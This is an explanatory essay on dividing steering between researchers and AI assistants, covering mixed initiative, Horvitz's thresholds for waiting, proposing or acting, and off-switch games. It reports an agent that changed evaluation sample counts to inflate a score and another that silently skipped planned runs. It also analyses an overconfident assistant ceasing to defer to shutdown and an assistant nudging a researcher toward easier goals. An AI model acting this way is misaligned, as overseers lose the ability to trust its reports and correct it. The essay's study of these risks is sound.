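# Who should steer when people and AI do research together

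## What does it mean to steer a research project?

Steering a research project means deciding which question to study, which leads to follow, when to change course and when to stop. The person who steers often also suggests directions and does the work, but these are separate activities. A doctoral student may come up with most of the ideas and run every experiment while a supervisor steers.

The distinction now matters for software too. AI assistants built on large language models (programs trained on large amounts of text, which can also write code and operate other programs) can search the literature, run experiments and write up results. As they work, they come across things that nobody asked them to look for. This happens often in research because the objective usually changes along the way. Researchers must choose which experiments to run, when to reformulate a conjecture and how to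 respond to a surprise, as Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues point out in *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a practical guide to working with these assistants in mathematics and machine learning.

Suppose a researcher has a model that predicts from a tumour sample whether the patient will respond to a cancer drug. It does well on samples from most hospitals but badly on samples from one, and the researcher asks an AI assistant why. The assistant goes through that hospital's records and notices that the staff changed their procedure for labelling patients as "responders" halfway through the collection period, so the label's meaning differs between early and later samples. This may well answer the researcher's question, but it also raises a different one, which is whether the labels from the various hospitals measure the same thing at all. If they don't, the model's good scores elsewhere may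 mean less than they seem to.

### Six decisions and four acts

Where a project goes depends on decisions of very different sizes. The broadest sets the research agenda, which is the questions that a person, group or field has chosen to work on and their order of priority. In the hospital case, that is the laboratory's choice to work on drug response. The next decisions are which question to ask, here why the model fails at this hospital, and how to answer it, perhaps by comparing this hospital's samples with the others for differences in tissue preparation, sequencing machine and patient age. Once the project is running, it needs regular next-step decisions about what to try, such as whether to look at the machines or the labels if tissue preparation turns out to make no difference. Execution covers how to do the chosen step, down to the statistical test and the treatment of missing values.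 Finally, someone decides what to report, including whether to mention the comparisons that showed no difference.

For each of these, a person or a machine can propose, decide, veto or carry out. Proposing means suggesting a direction and not pursuing it until the other party agrees. Deciding means committing the project to a direction, and this is the part that counts as steering. Vetoing means stopping something the other party has decided, and carrying out means doing the work.

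The table applies this grid to the workflow that Zimmer and colleagues recommend for long projects. The researcher supplies a question, tools and earlier work. An agent (a program that takes many steps by itself towards a goal) asks clarifying questions and writes a detailed plan. Once the researcher approves the plan, the agent runs a series of experiments and records each in a report that the researcher can read at any time.

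| Decision | Proposes | Decides | Can veto | Carries out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda | Researcher | Researcher | – | Both |
| Question | Researcher | Researcher | – | Agent |
| Plan | Researcher in outline, agent in detail | Researcher | – | Agent |
| Next step | Agent | Agent | Researcher | Agent |
| Execution | Agent | Agent | Researcher | Agent |
| What to report | Agent, in a running report | Researcher, for publication | – | Both |

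In the row for the plan, the agent makes most of the proposals and the researcher decides. In the next row, the agent also decides, and the researcher keeps a veto. The usefulness of that veto depends on how often the researcher checks the work. Zimmer and colleagues describe one project that ran for more than twenty hours without human intervention, and the agent's report on it covers more than 40 experiments. A researcher who reads such a report the next morning can still reject the results, but it is too late to veto the choices that led to them.

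In AI-assisted science, one party often proposes and the other decides. *A Survey of Human-AI Collaboration for Scientific Discovery* (2026) sorts 51 papers by who does what at three stages of research. When the task is to form hypotheses, software typically generates candidates and a person evaluates them. At the earlier stage of looking through data, the roles tend to be reversed, with software condensing the data into a map or a ranking and a person searching it for patterns. Because the survey excluded fully automated systems, it shows how designers divide the work when they keep a person involved, but not how often they do so.

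A proposer can have more power than the word suggests, because the proposer often determines the option set, the list of directions from which someone else chooses. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, raise this problem for machines that gather options for a human operator. If the machine filters the options and the operator cannot otherwise learn what they were, it is unclear which of them holds the power. Suppose the assistant in the hospital case offers to compare tissue preparation or sequencing machines but does not mention the labels. The researcher would make every decision without getting to consider the labels, which are the option that matters.

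Choices made during execution can also steer a project. Zimmer and colleagues caught an agent changing the number of samples in an evaluation to speed it up, which happened to improve the score and gave the new method an unfair advantage over the methods it was compared with. The change looked like a detail of execution, but it altered what the experiment measured. In a plot from another of their projects, one line stops early because the agent found a different setting more promising and never finished the remaining runs. That may have been a sensible decision, but it was also a small act of steering that a reader of the plot could easily miss.

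### Leading the conversation and leading the task

The idea that a person and a machine might share the lead came from teaching software. In 1970 Jaime Carbonell described SCHOLAR, a program that tutored students in the geography of South America. Earlier teaching programs relied on text, questions and expected answers that a teacher had entered in advance. SCHOLAR instead used a network of facts and concepts to generate its own questions and answer the student's. Carbonell called the result a mixed-initiative dialogue. *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Interaction* (Jiang and Arkin, 2015) identifies this as the first known use of the term. Initiative here means making the next move unprompted, whether by asking, proposing or acting. Mixed-initiative interaction is joint work in which either the person or the machine can take the lead, and the lead can pass between them.

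Over the next decades, dialogue researchers mostly treated the lead as a single thing that passes back and forth. In *Mixed Initiative in Dialogue* (1990), Walker and Whittaker applied rules for the transfer of control to 1,862 turns of conversation. They found that who held control and how it passed differed radically between people working on a task together and people giving and taking advice.

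In *Tracking Initiative in Collaborative Dialogue Interactions* (1997), Chu-Carroll and Brown argued for tracking two kinds of initiative separately. Dialogue initiative is the lead in the conversation, and task initiative is the lead in working out how to reach the goal. In their example, a student who wants to take a course on natural language processing to meet a seminar requirement asks an adviser who teaches it. If the adviser just gives the name, the adviser takes neither kind of initiative. If the adviser instead says that the student can't take the course because they lack a prerequisite, the adviser takes dialogue initiative, since the two are now talking about a problem the student hadn't raised, but the student still has to work out what to do. If the adviser also suggests taking distributed programming for the requirement and sitting in on the other course, the adviser takes task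 initiative as well.

They then labelled every turn in a set of planning conversations about moving freight by rail, in which one participant played the manager and the other played the system. In 26.3 percent of turns, the system led the conversation while the manager led the task. The system led the task in about 4 percent. So when the system spoke up unprompted, it was nearly always to inform or correct, and hardly ever to say what the two should do. The exact figures deserve caution. When three people labelled the same sample of dialogues, their agreement on who led the task was only moderate (a kappa of 0.57, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), probably partly because the split was so lopsided. Chu-Carroll and Brown also warn that these dialogues are not typical of collaboration in general.

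In research, task initiative is the kind that matters. An assistant can lead the conversation for an hour by asking questions without changing the project's direction, but it can also change that direction with one sentence. If it says "The labelling procedure changed in the middle," it is taking dialogue initiative by supplying a fact the researcher lacked. If it says "Let's find out whether the labels are comparable across hospitals," it is taking task initiative. Even then it isn't steering, because the researcher can still say no.

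Chu-Carroll and Brown also listed the cues that tend to shift the lead to the other party. Some are obvious, such as "Any suggestions?" or a silence. Others arise only when the listener checks a proposal against private knowledge and finds it invalid, ambiguous or worse than an alternative. The assistant's discovery is a cue of this second kind, because the researcher said nothing to invite a change of subject and the reason for one is in records that only the assistant has read.

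*Mixed-Initiative Interaction*, a group of short essays by Allen, Horvitz and colleagues (1999), gave the field a common definition of mixed initiative as a flexible strategy in which each party contributes what it is best suited to at the most appropriate time. The introduction mentions an early research assistant of this kind, a program called AIDE that helped people explore a dataset, made suggestions and took guidance on what to do next. James Allen's essay sorted mixed initiative into levels, which Ramakrishnan, Capra and Pérez-Quiñones (2002) illustrate with everyday dialogues in *Mixed-Initiative Interaction = Mixed Computation*. The simplest level is unsolicited reporting, as when a pizza line asks what size the caller wants, the caller answers that it should be a sausage pizza, and the system notes the topping and asks about size again. At the next level, one party opens a side conversation,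 for instance to clear up something it did not understand. At the most sophisticated level, the parties negotiate who leads, as when a husband and wife both have news and one asks who should go first.

Researchers in this tradition disagree about whether a machine may bring up a new goal. A Saarland University course page, *Mixed initiative*, describes a system for the same kind of planning task in which the person keeps the initiative on higher-level goals. The system cannot make original suggestions at that level, though it can point out that a goal needs to shift. Ferguson and Allen (2005), in *Mixed-Initiative Dialogue Systems for Collaborative Problem-Solving*, built their model so that goals can come from either side. Jiang and Arkin use a stricter standard. They assign initiative separately to goal setting, planning and execution, and count it as mixed only where each party has the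 authority to take control from the other. By that standard, an assistant that may only propose a new question does not share the initiative over goals.

### What a level of automation leaves out

A second tradition, which began with underwater robots, tried to put the division of labour on a scale. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, set out ten levels. At level 1 the human does everything. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers a full set of options, then a few, then one. At level 5 it acts on its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the human objects within a limited time. At levels 7 to 9 it acts first, and the levels differ in what it tells the human afterwards, while at level 10 it ignores the human.

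Engineers have used this ladder ever since, often for things it was not designed to measure. Johnson and colleagues note that its original title restricted it to "a single elemental decisive step", and that Sheridan later said he was surprised by how seriously people had taken it. A research project contains thousands of such steps. Johnson and colleagues also distinguish self-sufficiency (getting by without help) from self-directedness (freedom from outside control), two meanings of autonomy that the ladder combines. The twenty-hour session was highly self-sufficient, but its question came from the researchers.

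For research with AI, Zimmer and colleagues propose five levels:

- **Level 0, Classical:** the researcher uses ordinary software and no AI.
- **Level 1, Consultant:** a chatbot explains concepts, finds literature and helps with brainstorming. The researcher asks and evaluates.
- **Level 2, Typist:** the AI writes code or text but does not run it, and the researcher reviews every piece.
- **Level 3, Collaborator:** an agent writes code, runs it and fixes it. After each task the researcher reviews the output and assigns the next one.
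- **Level 4, Research Associate:** the agent works through a research plan for hours or days and does not wait for instructions between experiments.

The workflow in the table above is Level 4, the top of this scale. The researcher still provides the idea and an outline of the plan, reads the report from time to time, adjusts priorities and corrects the course. Zimmer and colleagues treat these corrections as an integral part of Level 4. Going from Level 3 to Level 4 mostly changes the next-step row, where the agent decides instead of the researcher. The agenda and question rows are the same at all five levels, so a project's level doesn't help identify who decides them. Zimmer and colleagues add that one project can use different levels for different tasks, which makes a single number for the whole project even harder to interpret.

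Two of the researchers' own projects, run with the same framework, left the agent different amounts of choice. In one, they asked it whether some spare memory could make a method for training language models work better, and left it to find out how. In the other, they wanted a proof of a specific mathematical bound, based on the techniques of either of two named papers. The agent tried the first paper's approach, failed, wrote up the failure and switched to the second. It chose its own next steps in both projects, but in the second the researchers had already set most of the options.

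A third project comes close to the hospital case. The researchers had a faulty method for pruning language models, which means deleting some of a model's internal weights to make it smaller. The method was meant to choose better weights to delete. They told an agent to find out why it failed, fix or replace it, and beat a set of existing methods. The agent concluded that the method could not be fixed. While analysing the failure, it noticed that pruning weakened some parts of the model's output far more than others, and it proposed a simple correction to apply after the deletions. This cut perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 18 to 50 percent across five model sizes. Zimmer and colleagues call this serendipity, but the instruction to "fix or replace" the method allowed for a new one, and the test of success stayed as the researchers had set it.

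The assistant in the hospital case has no such permission. Asking whether the labels are comparable would be a pivot, a change in the question or direction of a project already under way, and it would change what counts as success. The assistant can wait, carrying on with the original question and leaving any larger conclusion to the researcher. It can propose the new question and wait for an answer. Or it can start on the new question, perhaps by checking the labels from every hospital, and tell the researcher later. The last two options resemble rungs on Sheridan's ladder, but the ladder was made for a different situation in which, as Johnson and colleagues observe, only the human can request options, so the human always begins the activity. Here the assistant has found something that nobody requested. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes how to choose between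 holding back, asking and acting by weighing the benefits and drawbacks of each under uncertainty about what the user wants.

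## When should an assistant wait, propose or act?

An assistant rarely knows for certain what its user wants, so Horvitz has it use evidence, such as the text on the user's screen, to estimate how likely the user is to have a particular goal. In the hospital case, the goal would be to find out whether the labels mean the same thing at every hospital. Let p be the probability that the researcher wants to pursue that question now.

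The assistant can act by checking the labels from every hospital, or wait and carry on with the original question. The researcher either wants to pursue the new question or doesn't, so there are four possible outcomes. Horvitz gives each outcome a utility, a number between 0 and 1 for how good it is for the user. The utilities here are illustrative.

| | Researcher wants the new question | Researcher doesn't want it |
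|---|---|---|
| Assistant acts | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Assistant waits | 0.3 | 0.8 |

An unwanted check of every hospital scores only 0.2 because it takes time and leaves the researcher with results to sort through. Waiting when the researcher wants the new question answered scores 0.3 rather than 0, since the original question still gets an answer.

The expected utility of an option is the average of its two utilities, weighted by how likely each case is:

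Acting: 1.0 × p + 0.2 × (1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.8p

Waiting: 0.3 × p + 0.8 × (1 − p) = 0.8 − 0.5p

As p rises, acting gets better and waiting gets worse. They are equally good when 0.2 + 0.8p = 0.8 − 0.5p, which gives a threshold probability of p = 0.6/1.3, or about 0.46. The assistant should act when p is above this threshold and wait when it is below.

The same steps give a threshold of c/(c + b) for any utilities, where c is what the user loses when the assistant acts but should have waited (here 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6) and b is what the user loses when it waits but should have acted (here 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.7). Horvitz points out that the threshold shifts with the situation. It rises when the user is concentrating hard on something else, because an unwanted action does more harm then, and falls when the user is in a hurry, because missing a chance to help does more harm.

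The assistant can also ask. Horvitz calls this option dialogue, and in research it usually takes the form of a proposal. Suppose that proposing the new question has a utility of 0.85 if the researcher wants it and 0.65 if not. If the assistant already knew the answer, it would act in the first case (1.0) and wait in the second (0.8). A proposal leads to the same choices, but the interruption lowers the utility by 0.15 in either case. Its expected utility is 0.65 + 0.2p.

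The assistant should therefore wait when p is below 0.21, propose when it is between 0.21 and 0.75, and act when it is above 0.75. The old threshold of 0.46 is well inside the range for proposing, because a question helps most when the assistant can't tell whether waiting or acting is better. At p = 0.5, for example, proposing is worth 0.75, compared with 0.60 for acting and 0.55 for waiting.

### LookOut

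Horvitz built the rule into LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's email and calendar program Outlook. When the user opened a message, LookOut used a text classifier to estimate the probability that they would want to schedule something. Horvitz had trained the classifier on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. Depending on the probability, LookOut did nothing, asked whether the user wanted an appointment, or opened the calendar with the details already filled in. Users could set the utilities themselves or choose the two thresholds directly. If someone ignored a question, LookOut waited for a while, then its animated character made an apologetic gesture and disappeared.

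An assistant can offer help too early even when the user wants it. Horvitz recorded how long several users spent on a message before they called up the scheduling service themselves. This time increased with message length, and an S-shaped curve fitted the relationship well, so LookOut used message length to decide how long to wait before making an offer. Mutlu notes in *AI as Design Material*, a set of lecture slides on interaction design, that LookOut never became a product, but that the same pattern appears in Gmail's event detection and Apple's Siri Suggestions.

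Several of Horvitz's twelve principles carry over to research. One is to put off an action until it will be less distracting. Another is to be less precise when the assistant is less certain, and to prefer doing less but doing it correctly. When LookOut couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it showed the whole week. The assistant in the hospital case could likewise count how many of that hospital's labels predate the change in procedure. This takes little time and helps with the original question, whether or not the researcher wants to pursue the new one. A third principle is to limit the harm from poor guesses, for instance by working on a copy of the data that the researcher can throw away.

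### Why a pivot is not a calendar entry

If the researcher is busy with a grant application, interruptions are more disruptive. Suppose the utility of an unwanted proposal therefore drops from 0.65 to 0.50, with the other numbers unchanged. The threshold for proposing rises from 0.21 to 0.35, so the assistant waits more often. But the threshold for acting falls from 0.75 to 0.67, because proposing is also less attractive relative to acting. At p = 0.7, the assistant would previously have asked, but now it acts without asking. If the utility of an unwanted proposal is below about 0.33, the assistant never proposes; it waits when p is below 0.46 and acts when p is above it.

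For a calendar entry, this is reasonable. For a busy user, a filled-in appointment may be less trouble than a conversation about it, and anyone who doesn't want it can close the window. But a busy researcher is also less likely to notice a pivot to a new research question, and the assistant may have spent days on that question before they do. The calculation also ignores who made the decision, since a pivot the researcher wanted scores 1.0 whether or not the researcher chose it.

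Giving unwanted pivots a much lower utility doesn't solve this. If an unwanted pivot scores −1 instead of 0.2, and an unwanted proposal is back at 0.65, the assistant still acts without asking once p exceeds 0.92. As long as a wanted action scores higher than a wanted proposal, the assistant will stop asking at some level of confidence short of certainty.

*Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of assistants that offer help unprompted, argues that no benefit, however large, should let an assistant exceed what the user has authorised. Its model includes a record of what the user has permitted, for what purpose and until when. Only explicit consent changes this record, so a researcher doesn't authorise a sixth proposal by accepting the first five. An assistant that lacks permission may still ask for it.

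| Situation | Waits | Proposes | Acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant cannot propose | p below 0.46 | – | p above 0.46 |
| Unwanted proposal worth 0.65 | p below 0.21 | 0.21 to 0.75 | p above 0.75 |
| Unwanted proposal worth 0.50 | p below 0.35 | 0.35 to 0.67 | p above 0.67 |
| Unwanted proposal worth 0.50, and acting requires consent | p below 0.35 | p above 0.35 | Only after consent |

Requiring consent can lower expected utility. At p = 0.95, with an unwanted proposal worth 0.65, acting has an expected utility of 0.96 and proposing only 0.84. That loss seems acceptable for a pivot, which may come up a few times in a project, but it would be too much to accept for every missing value and every choice of statistical test.

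### Where research strains the rule

In principle, the rule can handle discoveries that are unlikely but very valuable. For the choice between waiting and proposing, the threshold of 0.21 comes from c, the loss from a needless proposal (0.15), and b, the gain from a wanted one (0.55). If the label problem could undermine the whole project, b might be twenty times as large. The threshold would then fall to about 0.013, so the assistant should mention any suspicion with better than a 1-in-75 chance of being right.

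But nobody can estimate such small probabilities well. An assistant that mistakes 1 in 500 for 1 in 50 will overwhelm the researcher with long shots. LookOut could learn from many similar emails, but a researcher may change direction only a few times in a project, and for different reasons each time.

Proposals also take much longer to assess than to make. A user can tell at a glance whether they want an appointment, but a researcher might need an afternoon with the hospital's records to judge whether the labels are worth a detour. A language model can produce twenty proposals like that in a minute. *Omakase* (Siangliulue, Bragg and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant of the same name that reads a project document and sends suggestions based on the literature. Ten researchers tried an early version, and none of them finished reading the suggestions in the time available.

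So the downside of a proposal depends on what else is waiting for the researcher's attention, but Horvitz's rule considers each proposal alone. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) studies this problem for several agents that share one person. Each agent lacks a piece of information and can search for it, ask the person, or do work that doesn't depend on it. The person can answer only one question at a time. Wang and colleagues show that no method of ranking the questions is optimal if it assesses each agent separately. Their method estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases, its average loss was within 0.07 percent of the lowest possible, and 18 to 31 percent lower than that of three standard rules for when to ask.

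They also found that an agent with other work to do can be better off asking sooner, because it can keep working while the person answers. The hospital assistant could do the same by proposing the new question, then comparing sequencing machines until the researcher replies. But the model assumes that the person's answers are always correct. That is plausible when the person is supplying a missing specification, but much less so when they are judging which question to spend the next month on.

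Another problem is that a proposal can change what the researcher thinks of next. Horvitz's calculation assumes the user already has a goal for the assistant to discover. In *Timing Matters* (2025), an experiment on generating ideas for writing, people who used a language model after thinking on their own had more ideas than people who used it first, and their ideas were less similar to the model's. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) describes two possible explanations from psychology. Bringing one idea to mind can make related ideas harder to recall, and people can borrow from an example without realising it.

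The evidence is mixed. *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (2026) reviews one design experiment in which AI made people less fixated on their first ideas, and another in which AI images made them more fixated and led to fewer, less original ideas. All of this evidence comes from writing and design, so the effect on someone in the middle of a research project could be larger or smaller. If fixation is a concern, the assistant can report that the labelling procedure changed and give the researcher time to think before it suggests what to do.

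Waiting may be worth more than the illustrative numbers suggest because, as Tang and colleagues point out, an assistant that stays silent can still observe more and speak later. Suppose this raises the value of waiting from 0.3 to 0.6 when the researcher wants the new question. If the value of an unwanted proposal is 0.65, the threshold for proposing then rises from 0.21 to about 0.38. But waiting can also do harm if the work continues on a mistaken assumption.

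In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how much agents lose by getting missing information late. They removed information from the instructions for 84 office, programming and tool-use tasks, then supplied it when the agent was 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of the way through, in more than 6,000 runs overall. On one set of tasks, agents that never learned a missing detail of the goal had a 0.40 chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts. Supplying the detail at 10 percent raised this to 0.78, almost as good as having it from the start. Supplying it at 30 percent raised the chance to only 0.50, and by 70 percent it no longer helped. Missing information about which data to use remained useful until about halfway. Some of these comparisons rest on very few tasks, and each task already had a correct goal that the instructions left out.

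These findings suggest that an assistant should ask almost immediately if it is unsure what the researcher meant by the original question. If it has an idea for a new direction, a short wait may do less harm, as long as the work in the meantime doesn't depend on the researcher's answer.

### Training models to time their interventions

The code editor Cursor makes the most direct use of a threshold like Horvitz's in current software. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes how the company trained the model in 2025 on users' reactions. In a simplified version of the scheme, the model receives a reward of 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. A suggestion is then worth showing only if its chance of acceptance is above 25 percent, which is c/(c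 + b) with c = 0.25 and b = 0.75. The new model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than the old one, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate.

This method depends on a huge number of small decisions, and the Tab model handles over 400 million requests a day. It also depends on acceptance being a good measure of value. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, focusing heavily on acceptance in its own coding assistant could favour many short, simple suggestions. A research assistant trained the same way might keep proposing one more control experiment and never question the labels. Its data wouldn't correct this habit because, as Tang and colleagues note, a system that stays silent doesn't get data on whether the user needed help.

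In *PRISM*, Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026) separate the probability that a user needs help from the probability that they will accept it. Their model offers help only if acceptance is likely enough, and this threshold falls as the need becomes more likely. They tested it on 233 recordings of people's activity in coding, writing and daily life, using a panel of language models to judge when help was welcome. Two earlier models, trained specifically to offer help, did so on nearly every suitable occasion, but about half of their offers were unwanted. PRISM offered help on almost 99 percent of suitable occasions, and 22.9 percent of its offers were unwanted.

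A threshold derived from costs, like those in the hospital example, is only useful if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that things the model gives a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time. When Fu and colleagues used uncalibrated probabilities in another test, a fixed threshold of 0.5 did better than either of the thresholds they derived from costs.

An assistant can also calculate whether a question is worth asking. In *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a language model lists what the user might want and estimates how likely each possibility is. It then simulates the possible answers to a question and calculates how much better its final choice would be, on average, once it had the answer. It asks only if this improvement outweighs the burden on the user. Across guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, the method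 matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. But it needs a fixed list of possible answers, and a researcher who hears a proposal to change direction may well reply with a third research question that isn't on the list.

Models that choose when to ask questions have timed them poorly. Gulati and colleagues also ran 300 sessions in which agents could ask whenever they liked. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 asked in 52 percent of its sessions, and its first question came on average 43 percent of the way through. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 percent, on average at the halfway point, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash never asked. An agent that has misunderstood the goal needs to ask much earlier than this.

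In conversation, models tend to make the opposite mistake and speak too early. For *When Should AI Chime In?*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) had 89 people hold 35 group chats, 21 of them about research topics. The participants then wrote 384 factual messages that could have helped the discussion, and marked the best moment and the acceptable range of moments for each. When 15 language models saw the whole transcript, they picked a moment that at least one participant considered best 57.8 percent of the time. This fell to 19.0 percent when they saw the chat one turn at a time and had to decide at each turn whether to speak. In that setting, they spoke before anyone's acceptable range had begun in 46.4 percent of cases, and after every range had ended in 1.0 percent.

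The task is hard for people too. Outsiders who read the chats turn by turn found a best moment in 23.7 percent of cases and spoke too early in 39.7 percent. In their written justifications for speaking, the models argued 92.8 percent of the time that the message was relevant at that point, and weighed the benefits of waiting only 0.14 percent of the time. This suggests that the models' weakness was estimating p in Horvitz's calculation but leaving out the rest.

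Training can improve an assistant's timing, but it can also make the assistant too quiet. *EgoVoice* (2026) tested spoken assistants that watch a person do a physical task. Training on preferred and rejected responses improved the timing of their interventions by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. *From Perception to Prediction and Intervention* (2026) tested assistants that watch live video and found that models trained specifically in when to speak can stay silent even when the user expects a response.

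The closest attempt to train an assistant for research meetings is CoLabScience, which Wu, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Excuse me, may I say something*. They had a language model write discussions among a pharmacologist, a medicinal chemist, a bioinformatician and a physician, based on the goals of published biomedical papers. A small model learned when to interrupt and a larger one learned what to say. The small model was right about whether to speak in 67.4 percent of cases, compared with 61.7 percent after ordinary fine-tuning and 50 percent for always staying silent. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that real meetings are messier than simulated ones.

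The choice of training examples matters more for steering. In each discussion, a model that had read the whole paper marked the turn that strayed furthest from the research goal, and the assistant learned to interrupt there. This is useful when a team is wasting time, but the assistant might also interrupt a team that has begun to wonder whether its labels are comparable, because that too strays from the stated goal.

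## What changes when the researcher's goal is still forming?

Horvitz's thresholds only make sense if the user already has a goal, and early in a project researchers often don't. Suppose the researcher in the hospital case hears about the change in labelling and replies that something is wrong with how the field measures response, but can't say what. Asking which question they want to pursue won't help, because they don't know yet. The assistant can help them find a question, but its help also affects which one they find.

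### Assistance games

The standard formal model of helping someone whose goal is hidden is the assistance game. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines it as a game between a human and a robot. Only the human knows how much each outcome is worth. The robot starts with probabilities for what the human might want, and the human knows these probabilities too. In each round, both players see the state of the world, act, and see what the other did. They receive the same reward, which depends on the human's actual goal, so both gain when the human teaches the goal and the robot learns it.

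In their example, a workshop makes paperclips, worth 0.49 each to the human, and staples, worth 0.51. The human makes two items while the robot watches, then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1.00, so a human working alone would make two staples. If the human does that here, the robot will infer a strong preference for staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, giving up 0.02, the robot will make 50 of each, worth 50, which is a gain of 4.1.

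*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows that the same model gives the robot a reason to defer. The robot can take an action, propose it and wait, or switch itself off. In the hospital case, the assistant could start on the new question, propose it or drop it. Suppose the new question is worth 10 if it serves the researcher's goal and −10 if it doesn't, and the assistant thinks there is a 60 percent chance that it does. Starting on it is worth 2 on average, and dropping it is worth 0. Proposing it is worth 6 on average, provided the researcher always accepts a question that serves the goal and rejects one that doesn't.

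At 95 percent confidence, acting is worth 9 and proposing is worth 9.5. If interruptions have no downside and the researcher never errs, proposing is at least as good as acting at any level of confidence. The assistant waits because it can learn about the goal from the researcher's answer, so it doesn't need a separate rule about obedience.

### When the reason to defer disappears

If the researcher misjudges a proposal with probability e, proposing is worth 6 − 10e when the assistant is 60 percent confident, which is better than acting only if e is below 0.40. When the assistant is 95 percent confident, e must be below 0.05. In this example, the assistant should defer only while the researcher is less likely to be wrong than it is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not let the toddler switch it off.

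*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result: when the human's rationality is limited, the robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human wants. But a very uncertain robot asks too often to be useful, as *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from, which is very large in research.

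This makes the argument a weak basis for human steering. The assistant in the hospital case has read records that the researcher hasn't, so it may well conclude that it is the better judge. If it is overconfident, it will stop deferring just when the researcher most needs to correct it. In the off-switch game, the human's decision is also the only source of information about the goal. An assistant that can study the researcher's notes and past papers might estimate that it would do better to avoid being stopped, learn what it can from them, and then decide.

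### A goal that moves during the work

Later work made assistance games much larger. Most earlier examples had around ten possible goals or fewer, while *AssistanceZero* (2025) handles about 10^400. But it still assumes that one of those goals is the right one from the start. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) also assumes that the human knows the objective.

In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) let the human's preference change every round. They prove that, over enough rounds, their methods earn the pair at least about 63 percent of the reward from the best fixed pair of strategies. The proof assumes the whole sequence of preferences is fixed before play begins. If preferences can depend on what the players do, the guarantee fails in the worst case. Suppose the assistant must guess which of ten things the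 human wants, and the human has only nine signals. In hindsight, some fixed code would have worked at least 90 percent of the time, but an adversary who picks each new preference after seeing the earlier rounds can hold the pair's success rate to 50 percent, however long they practise.

This shows that the guarantee rests on an assumption that routinely fails in research, because what the assistant finds changes what the researcher wants to know next. It doesn't show that help must fail, since a researcher isn't an adversary.

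*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single fixed goal with a set of goals in ordinary language that can grow, shrink and change. A shopper might start with "buy cake ingredients", then decide on a vanilla cake for twelve, then add that it must contain no dairy. The reward is the number of current goals that the assistant satisfies. This describes a goal that is still forming much better, but an assistant that can influence the set could raise its reward by steering the user towards goals that are easy to satisfy.

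Showing people options can work better than asking them what they want. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) simulated users whose wishes range from vague to specific, and who can express a wish only after the conversation has brought it up. One small model, told to help users discover what they wanted, mostly asked clarifying questions that the users couldn't answer, and its discovery score on a drawing task fell from 45.6 to 40.0 out of 100. Another model, given the same instruction, offered concrete options, and its score on creative writing rose from 35.2 to 39.0. Further training raised this to 45.2.

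The benefit for real users was less clear. In a study of 75 people doing writing tasks, 84 percent of those using a trained model rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80 percent for the untrained version. Some participants found the options overwhelming or somewhat standardised.

In the hospital case, the assistant should offer specific possibilities rather than ask what the researcher would like to know about the labels. It could ask which of these interests them most: how often the two procedures disagree about the same patient, whether other hospitals changed their procedures too, or whether "responder" should mean a smaller tumour or a longer life. Any of these might make the researcher realise what was bothering them.

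Kim and colleagues assume that users are already disposed towards whatever they discover, so the assistant can't lead them to a new goal. They acknowledge that people may instead build their goals during the interaction, which would give the assistant more influence. They found a real reversal of preference in only 4 of the 75 conversations, but the writing sessions averaged about 15 minutes, while a research question can change over months.

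### Nudging towards an easier question

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when the assistant can change the goal. Suppose the researcher settles on asking whether "responder" can mean the same thing at every hospital, and the chance of answering that is 30 percent. An easier question, whether dropping the early samples fixes the model's score at this one hospital, has an 80 percent chance of being answered. The researcher currently values an answer to the hard question at 10 and an answer to the easy one at 2.

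The assistant could nudge the researcher towards the easy question by mentioning it first, calling the hard one a long shot, or leaving out a dataset that would make the hard one more attractive. Suppose the nudge works and the researcher then values the easy question at 10.

| Assistant's score depends on | No nudge | Successful nudge |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher's original goal | 0.3 × 10 = 3 | 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 |
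| Researcher's final goal | 0.3 × 10 = 3 | 0.8 × 10 = 8 |

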